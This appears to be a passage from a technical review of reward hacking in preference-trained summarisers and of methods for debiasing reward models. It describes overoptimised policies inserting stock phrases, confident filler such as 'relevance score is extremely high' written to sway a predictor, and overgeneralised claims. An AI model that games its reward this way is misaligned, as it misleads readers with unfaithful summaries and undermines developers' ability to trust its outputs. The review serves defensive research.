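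They published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised summariser. This is about twenty times the 12 nats that Aouad and colleagues' theory treats as useful for a dataset of this size. The samples are summaries of eight unrelated Reddit posts, and they are remarkably alike:

- All eight describe the problem as "negatively effecting" something, use a version of the non-word "thoghtwise" and include a crude insult.
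- Six describe someone as acting "stubbornly".
- Six mention an attempted compromise, usually in the words "despite tried reasonable compromise offer".
- All eight close with a plea such as "pls halp".

The posts' topics include a broken fridge, a roommate who charges a guest rent and questions about old scars. The appendix prints the writers' own summaries but not the full posts, so some of the details could be real. But none of the writers' summaries mentions a compromise, and it is hard to believe that six of the eight writers had offered one. These details are probably what Maynez and colleagues call extrinsic hallucinations. The generated summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, as Stiennon and colleagues point out.

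The language is unscholarly, as expected from a policy trained on Reddit posts, but the phrases may have a similar function to prestige phrasing. People asking for advice often explain what they have tried, what is at stake and what help they want, and a good summary includes those details when the post does. The reward model may have learned to reward signs of these details, which the policy then added to every summary. A policy trained on medical papers might similarly end every summary with "important implications for clinical practice", even when the paper discusses none.

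The eight samples show that an overoptimised summariser can reuse particular phrases for almost any source, but they come from an extreme policy and are weak evidence about ordinary training. Labellers gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of summaries from the larger policy trained with the normal KL penalty, compared with 20% of those from the supervised summariser of the same size and 23% of the human-written summaries.

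### Summaries written for the scorer

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a milder example in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise LinkedIn members for job recommendations, drawing on each member's profile, professional records, job applications and searches. The reward comes from a larger language model, which predicts from the summary and a job advertisement whether the member applied for that job. The larger model is not given the original records, so it cannot check whether the summary is faithful to them.

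The team compared several rewards. The simplest gives one point for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. Another uses the predictor's confidence:

R = (2y − 1) · (log p(yes) − log p(no))

Here y is 1 if the member applied and 0 if not, and p(yes) and p(no) are the predictor's probabilities for the two answers. A confident prediction receives a large reward if it is correct and an equally large penalty if it is wrong.

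This formula rewards summaries that make the predictor overconfident. Suppose the predictor is right about 60% of jobs. If it is about 73% confident each time, the difference in log-probabilities is 1 and the average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the summary makes it about 98% confident but no more accurate, the difference is 4 and the average reward rises to 0.8. The team also limited rewards to between −4 and 6, so the largest gain was bigger than the largest loss. If the predictor were confident enough to reach both limits, the average reward at 60% accuracy would be 2.0. Under the simple reward, the average would be 0.6 in all three cases.

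Arora and colleagues report that summarisers trained on the confidence reward wrote mostly about job-search activity and included little from the other sources. In their example, which is based on synthetic data, the summary of a system administrator repeats several times that the member has applied for similar jobs. It claims that the member is "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and adds that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high". It omits Linux, Azure and 3.5 years of experience, all of which the untrained model had mentioned in its summary of the same person.

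An LLM judge then evaluated summaries from each version, and human annotators checked its verdicts. Coverage is the share of the sources that a summary reflects, and conciseness falls when a summary repeats itself. The third reward in the table depends on how well the predictor ranks several jobs.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
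| Confidence in the correct answer | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Correct ranking of jobs | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

The confidence reward made summaries more repetitive and less accurate, but it barely changed coverage. The small change in coverage is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy ignored most sources. A source may count as covered even if it is only mentioned in passing, so the measure could miss a shift in emphasis. Even so, the scores are stronger evidence of repetition and unsupported statements than of omission.

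Sentences like "the relevance score is extremely high" are the closest known case of a summariser adding assertive phrases that benefit only its score. They contain no information about the person, but they could make the predictor more confident. Ordinary summarisation may leave less room for this, because the reward model has access to the source and scores the summary itself instead of using it to predict something else.

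The policy could also influence the predictor by adding a ranked list of jobs that the member might want. It sometimes did this when there was no penalty for extra paragraphs, although the prompt did not ask for a list. Arora and colleagues thought these lists might be useful but could not verify them for every member. Another summary credited a teacher with public speaking and proficiency in Microsoft Office, although the profile listed only a job and an education. The team attributes this to the model's general knowledge and regards it as a helpful guess, but it is still unfaithful by the definition used for summaries. The reward did not necessarily cause it.

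### Summaries that lose their emotion

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that preference training made summaries less intense, which suggests that it does not favour every kind of emphatic language. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on Reddit posts and news articles chosen for their clear emotional tone, then scored the sentiment of the summaries with an automatic classifier. The models trained on preferences tended to state the facts neutrally where a supervised summariser might call a situation "deeply concerning".

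Their main measure is the variance of the sentiment scores, which falls as summaries become uniformly neutral.

| Training | KL penalty coefficient | Sentiment variance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 0.210 | |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |

The paper summarises the reduction as 30% to 40%, but it depends on the setting. Variance also fell in models trained with Direct Preference Optimisation. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and found the PPO versions more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1 against 3.4 for the supervised ones. The change in tone therefore seems real, at least in these models.

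The explanation is less convincing. Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty, which they say accounts for about 82% of the pressure against emotional words. But their figures split the influence of each part of the objective into positive and negative shares, which are 18% and 82% for the KL penalty and 42% and 58% for the reward model. So about 82% of the penalty's own influence on emotional words was negative, which doesn't show how much of the total pressure came from the penalty.

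A stronger penalty should keep a policy closer to the supervised summariser, whose summaries had the most varied sentiment, but the summaries in the table became more neutral as the penalty increased. Something else in the training may have caused this change, but these results do not show what it was.

Removing "deeply concerning" does not make a summary unfaithful, because everything that remains can still be true, but the reader loses a sign of how strongly the writer felt. The study does not measure prestige phrasing, so a policy might remove emotional words and still add "robust evidence". Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rewards always push towards stronger language. Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimised policy did move towards stronger language, with insults and pleas for help.

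Rewards for factual consistency can cause omission too, by favouring short summaries with few numbers, as Eisenstein and colleagues found in another experiment.

### A search for overused topic words

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* used a reward that compared topic phrases from each summary with topic phrases from its sources, so the policy might have learned to hack the reward by repeating those phrases. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries from their trained policies and found no such pattern. If none of the 200 summaries had the problem, its true rate is probably below 1.5%.

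This is useful counter-evidence, but mentioning the same topic ten times would hardly have raised the reward, because a separate language model extracted five topics from each summary and compared them with the topics of the sources. A second reward, added after early summaries ran to as much as five times the target length, discouraged padding by favouring summaries close to the target. The topic reward also did not come from people's preferences, so there was no direct reason for it to favour an authoritative tone. And readers looking for repeated topic words could easily overlook one "notably" in each summary.

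The study also found that repetition can occur without reward hacking. More than 3% of the supervised summariser's outputs were excessively long and repetitive, compared with fewer than 0.2% of outputs from the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

For comparison, the team trained the same small model against a publicly available reward model of human preferences. Training slightly lowered the news summaries' coverage of the sources' topics, from 0.513 to 0.492, and the precision of the summaries' topics, from 0.622 to 0.583. On scientific papers, both measures rose. These results are too mixed to show that a preference reward makes summaries omit content, and the team did not report which phrases the reward encouraged.

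### Claims that go beyond the research

Strengthened claims are common in the summaries that people read. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised, looking for conclusions broader than the original ones. For example, the summary "nurses prefer 12-hour shifts" would turn the nurse survey's result about 42 people at one hospital into a claim about a profession.

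Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to be worse than older ones.

There is good reason to suspect that rewards contribute when summarisers drop the details that limit a finding. Reward models penalise hedging, and crowdworkers report fewer errors in confident text. In Li and colleagues' study, AI reviewers gave research papers lower ratings when a rewrite narrowed the scope of their claims. A policy trained on scores with these biases would have an incentive to leave those details out.

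Peters and Chin-Yee tested finished models, which differ in their training text, size and instructions as well as in their rewards, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. Models may also have learned to overgeneralise from news stories and press releases about research. Or they may drop qualifications such as "at one hospital" because a summary has to be short and these look like minor details.

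One of Stiennon and colleagues' random samples shows a similar change in a summariser that did train on a preference reward. The source is a news article about a crying toddler whose family had to leave a plane. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified". Two other models' summaries attribute this opinion to the airline. If the article does the same, the policy presented the airline's defence of its own conduct as an independent finding.

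The labeller gave that summary 4 out of 7 for accuracy and gave full marks to the larger policy's summary, which kept the attribution. So people can notice this kind of error when they rate accuracy separately. The published samples for the article include no summary from a supervised model of the smaller size, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning introduced the mistake.

### Four kinds of exploit

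The cases fall into four groups, and some summarisers belong to more than one.

| Change | Clearest case | Is the summary still faithful? | Evidence that the reward causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added phrases | Stock phrases in Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimised summaries | Often not | Strong for extreme optimisation, limited for ordinary training, none for scholarly phrases |
| Strengthened claims | Overgeneralised summaries of research | No | Weak, although the problem itself is common |
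| Copying | Whole sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries | Usually | Strong for the 2019 models, weaker for later ones |
| Omission | Loss of emotional language | Usually | Moderate that preference training causes it, weak on which part of training is responsible |

The evidence is best for copying, partly because copying is easy to measure. A short program can count the words a summary shares with its source. It can also count a particular phrase, but researchers first have to suspect that phrase. Strengthened claims are harder to measure because someone has to compare the meaning of each claim with the evidence behind it.

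Researchers could test whether rewards make summaries overgeneralise by applying Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison to one model before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions would summarise the same papers at the same length. If the trained version dropped qualifiers such as "at one hospital" more often, and the reward model scored summaries higher without them, the reward would be the likely cause. The same summaries could also show whether "landmark" and "robust" become more common after training.

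## Training reward models to ignore style

If a reward model gives extra points for the word "robust" regardless of the source text, the developer can try to remove that bonus before using the model to train a summariser. Researchers have done this by changing the preference data, by splitting the score into separate parts for quality and style, and by editing the reward model after training. They tested these methods on chat, maths, safety and legal tasks but reported no results for summarisation, so any judgement about how well the methods would work on summaries is partly inference.

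### A tie for phrasing, a winner for facts

A developer can teach a reward model what to ignore by adding counterfactual pairs to its training data. For the nurse survey, two such pairs might look like this:

| First summary | Second summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "At one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts." | "Notably, at one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts." | Tie |
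| "At one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts." | "At one hospital, 16 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts." | First is better |

The summaries in the top row differ only in style, so they should get the same score. Those in the bottom row differ in one fact, and the source shows which is right. Adding words like "robust" or "peer-reviewed" changes what a summary claims, so the developer has to check the source before labelling pairs that differ in this way. Labelling them all as ties would teach the reward model to ignore false claims.

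A tie counts as half a win for each summary. If d is the difference between their scores, the training loss for a tie is

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

which is smallest when d is zero. Ties therefore pull a phrase's bonus towards zero, but it can take many of them. In the earlier invented example, summaries containing "notably" won 620 of 1,000 pairs, and a reward model that could detect only that word gave it a bonus of 0.49 points. Adding 1,000 ties would make this 1,120 wins out of 2,000 and cut the bonus to 0.24. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 9,000 ties. Pairs that differ in a fact should reduce the bonus too, by improving the reward model's judgement of faithfulness.

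### Changing the content and leaving the style alone

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of pair in a method called Crome. Crome starts from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, in which the true quality of an answer depends only on the question and on the answer's causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance. The answer also has spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, which may accompany good answers in the training data without making them good. The developer doesn't need to know what the spurious attributes are.

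The method has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the causal attributes that matter for a question.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The rewrite and the original form a pair with a known winner.
3. The team puts pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
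4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the team keeps the ones it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the new ones together.

The ties in step 3 work because two summaries of the nurse survey are equally useless as summaries of a report on library opening hours. The reward model should therefore give them the same score however they differ, including in stylistic ways that nobody has listed. The ties also cover style that changes along with content. When the language model makes a summary more complete in step 2, the summary usually gets longer, and step 3 then teaches the reward model that the extra length has no value of its own.

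Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, which are closer to the "notably" pair above. A paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong. A script that inserts "Notably" avoids this problem but covers only the words on its list. Adding ties of any kind worked better than using only the pairs from step 2, and ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank the better of two answers higher.

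Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula from 79.1% to 85.5%. In a best-of-n test on 2,985 prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers Crome selected with those an ordinary reward model selected. With n = 4, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With n = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that were not ties in both cases, so its advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection.

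The paper also proves, for an idealised reward, that the error in what the model learns grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes, which would explain why nobody has to list them. However, the proof assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't change the spurious ones. This is rarely true of summaries, since adding a missing result also makes a summary longer.

### Summaries of the wrong document

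Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, had already used mismatched pairs, without rewriting anything. They started with 700,000 preference pairs from chat, maths and safety datasets. For each prompt, they borrowed the preferred and rejected answers to two other random prompts. They labelled an answer written for the prompt as better than any borrowed one, even if raters had rejected it, and labelled two borrowed answers as a tie. This gave 14 new pairs for every original pair. Most were too easy to teach the model much, so the team took a random half and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs.

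They tested the method by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers and none of the rejected ones. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing prestige phrasing. When only one answer in an original pair has the phrase, that answer always wins. But the same answers also appear under other prompts, where they lose or tie. Across the original pair and all 14 new ones, before any filtering, an answer with the phrase would win only about 53% of its pairings against answers without it, counting a tie as half a win.

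The team then inserted the phrase into 5% to 50% of another model's answers and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers. The reward model trained with borrowed answers chose answers containing the phrase less often than the ordinary one. Real phrases would be harder to handle in one respect, because a word like "robust" can accurately describe the evidence, unlike the planted phrase, which is never informative.

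With best-of-64, the average length of the selected answers fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, while their win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. For policies trained with Direct Preference Optimisation, the win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but from 33.5% to 52.5% after correcting for length. Leaving out the ties made little difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the pairs with a clear winner.

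Other researchers have also had some success with the method. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that it was effective, and Srivastava and colleagues used it as a baseline for Crome. The table shows their RewardBench results for the 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
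| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety. The hard chat questions are the most relevant to style, because they include answers whose polished writing hides a flaw. RRM did better on these questions, although each method won in three of the six pairs of models compared. Both methods also remained sensitive to wording. When the team paraphrased texts, added irrelevant text or made other changes that should not affect the ranking, accuracy fell by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM in the version of the test that compares two answers directly.

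RRM's approach suits summarisation because a summary has to match its source. A polished summary of the wrong document is certain to be worse than a plain summary of the right one, so the developer can label the pair without paying a rater or relying on a language model's rewrite. Each summary keeps its phrasing when it is paired with the wrong document, so "landmark" will often appear in the rejected summary.

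The weakness is that a reward model can detect an easy document swap from the topic and still score a summary higher for the word "robust" when comparing two summaries about nurses. Borrowing summaries from sources on the same topic would make the task harder. Ties would then need to be labelled more carefully, because two summaries borrowed from similar documents might not be equally wrong.

### Separate scores for length and quality

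Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the preference data unchanged and altered the reward model. Their model has two final layers, or heads, which produce a quality score and a length score. The two scores together have to predict which answer raters preferred. An extra term in the training loss pushes them apart:

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

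Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared how often their answers beat the supervised model's at each average length. At a given length, policies trained on the quality score won more often than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Subtracting a length penalty from the ordinary score also helped, but less. The result held for PPO and for a simpler algorithm without a value network.

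The same design could separate out prestige phrasing if the developer replaced length with a count of listed phrases. But removing the correlation between phrase count and quality score can also remove real differences in quality. In the "notably" example, the word appears in the more faithful summary in 70% of pairs. A reward model that judged faithfulness perfectly and ignored the word would still give higher average scores to summaries containing it, because more of them are faithful. To bring the correlation to zero, the quality score would have to deduct about 0.55 points for "notably", while the other head added them back. Because that head is discarded, the policy would be penalised for using a harmless word.

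Another difficulty is that the correlation is hard to estimate for rare phrases. If 1% of summaries contain "landmark", more than a quarter of batches of 128 will have no example of it, so the correlation is undefined in those batches and very noisy in the rest. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) met this sparsity problem in *From Lists to Emojis* when they used two heads to reduce biases towards particular formats, and they adapted the method to deal with it.

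### A hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create a bias. They took a preference dataset, removed every example that used lists, and added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They tested each reward model on 200 further pairs of this kind, where an unbiased model should choose the answer with the list about half the time.

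| Share of added pairs | List preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100. Adding bold-text pairs in the same way, at 0.70% of the data, raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. These pairs have an unusually large effect because the two answers differ in nothing else, so only the list can explain the label. Preference data for summaries rarely isolates a phrase like this, so 100 ordinary pairs containing "landmark" should have much less effect. The result still suggests that a small number of ties between answers that differ only in style might remove much of a bias, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

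Deleting biased examples worked poorly. The reward model still slightly favoured bold text after the team removed every example containing it, and heavy filtering discards so much data that the reward model performs worse. The team also tested a public reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. Its preference for bold text had fallen from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%.

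GPT-4 had strong formatting biases of its own and chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time. It also judged the best-of-n results for both Crome and RRM, so these biases affect how much weight to put on those results. The length correction used for RRM does not adjust for other kinds of style.

### Editing a finished reward model

*One Bias After Another*, the Stanford study that found reward models penalise hedging, also proposes a correction that requires no retraining. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents the source and the summary as a long list of numbers, h. The last layer turns this into a score by taking a weighted sum, w · h. The researchers run texts with and without a feature through the model and average the difference in h. Scaled to length one, that average gives a direction p associated with the feature. They then subtract that direction before computing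 the score:

new score = w · (h − α(p · h)p)

At α = 1, the direction no longer affects the score, so the feature's average bonus is exactly zero on the texts that p was derived from. Testing whether the correction works more generally requires other texts.

Training to reduce the bias against hedging mostly worked. All five reward models penalised uncertain answers less. On questions where a model could identify the correct answer, it still scored direct answers above hedged ones, and on the others it now favoured hedged ones. Average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench did not change. Training to reduce length bias lowered that accuracy slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, but the average absolute correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

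The effect of the correction depends on its strength, α, and on the reward model. In the test that attached a low, medium or high confidence label to the correct answer, setting α to 1 raised the correlation between the favoured label and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for both. A developer therefore needs test data to choose α for each reward model.

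The method failed on sycophancy. Whenever subtracting a direction for agreement with the user reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also made something else worse, such as by reducing agreement with correct ones. Invented credentials probably pose the same problem. Subtracting a single direction for "peer-reviewed" would remove the bonus whether or not the source mentions peer review, but the reward model has to distinguish the two cases. The correction looks much more promising for "notably", which shouldn't raise the score in either case.

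*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the last layer's weights w instead of h. Subtracting a direction from either gives the same score, so the method is mathematically almost identical to the Stanford one. It differs mainly in how it finds the directions. Liu and colleagues collect pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, keep only the pairs where the reward model prefers the hacked answer, and average the difference in h for each kind of hack.

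Their benchmark has 1,203 such pairs, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a specific flaw while keeping its length and structure. Two kinds of flaw closely resemble prestige phrasing. Fake or unsupported authority corresponds to an invented credential, and removing appropriate caveats strengthens a claim. On average, the eight reward models tested preferred the good answer in only 60% of the pairs with missing caveats.

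For each reward model, the team targeted the three or four kinds of professional flaw that the model handled worst. On those flaws, the edit added an average of 21.1 percentage points to the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher, compared with 7.4 points for the better of two attempts at retraining on the same examples. The gain on fake authority was smaller, with the average share across the eight models rising from about 75% to 84%, compared with 80% after retraining. On the general-purpose pairs where polished writing hid a flaw, the share fell from about 80% to 79%. The edit therefore helped with the kinds of flaw that supplied its examples but did not make the models less susceptible to polish in general.

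The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. A value of 1 cancels the bonus for a direction, and a higher value turns it into a penalty. At 2.5, a feature that used to add one point now subtracts 1.5. This suits a benchmark in which the answer with the fake authority is always the worse one. In summarisation, however, "peer-reviewed" is sometimes true, and a reward model edited this way might still penalise it.

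### Does the developer need to know the phrase?

| Method | What the developer supplies | Must the developer name the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Ties with an inserted phrase | A list of decorative phrases | Yes |
| Crome | A language model that can identify and change the content that matters | No |
| RRM | Summaries of other sources | No |
| *ODIN* | A way to measure the style feature | Yes |
| *One Bias After Another* | Texts with and without the phrase | Yes |
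| *HARVE* | Good and bad summaries, including cases where the reward model picks the bad one | No, but the examples must contain that kind of exploit |

Methods that need a list of phrases are the easiest to check, because the developer can measure the bonus for each phrase before and after the correction. But the list can go out of date during training. If "robust" stops raising the score, the policy can still raise it with "compelling", unless the correction also covers similar words. A direction in h might cover them better than a word count, since words with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, but nobody has tested this on prestige phrasing.

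Crome and RRM both work without a list of stylistic features, but only Crome uses pairs that differ in a single fact. A developer could combine the two methods, using mismatched sources to discourage the reward model from favouring unlisted stylistic features and small factual edits to teach it the difference between a modest majority and a "robust preference".

### When removing one bias feeds another

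Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias can push a policy towards another. Three of these researchers also worked on the Stanford correction. Their main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO against a leading reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. They used four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths.

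| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its stated confidence also became less reliable as a sign of whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

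Lamparth and colleagues think the policy's answers became more confident because reward models score confident answers higher and hedging takes up tokens. That could explain the higher confidence, but the 15-percentage-point fall in accuracy may have other causes, such as shorter answers leaving out useful steps. For a summariser, both pressures would favour dropping qualifiers. "Nurses prefer 12-hour shifts" is shorter than "At one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts" and sounds more certain.

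The exponential tilting formula shows how one bias can feed another. Suppose length and confidence each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, have a correlation of ρ under the supervised summariser, and add to the score in proportion to their size. If each extra standard deviation of length earns a points, removing that bonus changes the policy's average confidence by

−ρa/λ

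where λ is again the KL coefficient. If shorter summaries tend to sound more confident, so that ρ = −0.3, then with a = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 average confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. The reward for confidence has not changed at all. A test of the reward model on a fixed set of summaries would show that the length bonus had gone and nothing else had moved.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They hold the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed and vary only the policy at the start of training. Depending on that policy, the correction can succeed, succeed with side effects, shift the bias elsewhere or make the outputs worse. No score computed on the test data can distinguish these cases, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

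They also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models using best-of-n. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. On a set of chat prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when the team pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within each prompt the four newer reward models now tended to give higher scores to shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was larger than the original one. On maths questions, the correction strengthened all four models' bias towards longer answers.

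A summarisation developer could easily make the same mistake. Long documents tend to have long summaries, so a length trend measured across all documents partly reflects differences between the documents. Subtracting that trend from reward model scores can overcorrect comparisons between a policy's summaries of the same document. The same problem can arise with phrases, since "randomised trial" is common in summaries of medical papers and rare in summaries of council minutes.

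Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the correction from *One Bias After Another*, the only method described above that they tested again. It did better than the other correction, improving the quality of the selected chat answers for four of the five reward models and lowering it for one. They cite *ODIN* as another method that targets a single feature, but did not re-test it, Crome, RRM or *HARVE*. Crome and RRM target many features at once, so the argument applies to them less directly, but they still need testing on what a policy writes.

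The team reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution, where one bias shrinks but another grows. Twelve showed that the resulting policy or selected answers had improved, but their evaluations covered too few other biases to show that none had grown.

One proposed way to test a corrected reward model is to optimise against it, using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, and compare the outputs with those from the uncorrected model. Developers should measure true quality and several features that the correction did not target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with two or more starting models from different families, and report whether the correction changed the spread of scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL coefficient.

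Testing a summariser trained against a reward model that no longer favours "robust" would mean counting other prestige phrases, hedges, qualifiers such as "at one hospital" and copied text, and checking a sample of summaries for faithfulness. Best-of-64 sampling on a few hundred documents would be a good first test because it needs little compute. It could still miss a phrase that the supervised summariser almost never writes, because such a phrase may appear only after many steps of reinforcement learning.

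## Ensembles, penalties and monitoring during training

A developer can also leave the reward model's training data as it is and change how training uses the scores. The options are to combine several reward models, limit how far the policy can move from its starting point, add fixed penalties for known tricks, and watch the policy's outputs for early signs of reward hacking. Researchers have tried most of these on summarisation, but they mainly measured overall quality, so their results provide little evidence about particular phrases.

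### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same summary. The members usually learn from the same preference data but differ in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. If they make different mistakes, a phrase that one member overrates will earn little from the group. The developer can combine their scores in several ways:

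- The mean counts every member equally.
- The median ignores one or two extreme scores.
- The mean minus the standard deviation lowers the score when members disagree.
- The minimum accepts only the most pessimistic score.

The last three need care because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores. One member could score every summary of the nurse survey three points higher than another and fit the labels equally well, and the minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring member. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

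They also tested how much the source of the differences between ensemble members matters. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five as a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons, the largest models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. Similar accuracy on held-out labels therefore doesn't mean that policies trained with two reward models will develop the same habits.

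The table shows how often summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the supervised summariser's. Each ensemble uses the mean score of its five members.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds only | 87.3% |
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |

A larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons. It was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share some of their mistakes. The team therefore repeated the test with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on that data. With 64 summaries to choose from, the ensemble with different pretraining seeds again did best, and the differences were statistically significant.

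Gleave and Irving had earlier obtained poor results with an ensemble in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They suspected that its members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model, although each had a new final layer and was trained on a random half of the data. However, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models with the same base model still gave different estimates of how much better the preferred answer was.

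Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and so does running them all on every summary. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute because its members share everything except the final layer. Sharing also saves memory, but it may make the members' scores too similar.

### A phrase that every member likes

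An ensemble offers little protection against a mistake that all its members make. Suppose five reward models give a summary the same score, and then someone adds the word "landmark". The table compares a score increase from one faulty model with a smaller increase from all five.

| Bonus from each member | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
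| 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The mean gives the same bonus whether it comes from one faulty ensemble member or is shared among the members. The other three methods remove the faulty member's bonus but keep most of the shared one. By the odds rule for exponential tilting, with λ at 0.05, even the minimum would let the share of summaries containing "landmark" rise from 1% to 17%.

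Adding members to the ensemble would not remove the bonus they share. If each member's bonus combines a shared 0.2 points with an individual error that has a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging five members reduces that standard deviation to 0.13 and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.03, but the shared 0.2 points remain in both cases.

For the same reason, Eisenstein and colleagues' Reddit summaries doubled in length even with an ensemble. When the team trained for factual consistency instead, ensembles improved the results only slightly, probably because every member gave high scores to short summaries. The team suggests that disagreement between members is a good warning for borderline texts but a poor one for texts far from the training data, where all members can be wrong in the same direction. A sentence with five prestige words could be that far from the training data.

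### A more favourable result with synthetic labels

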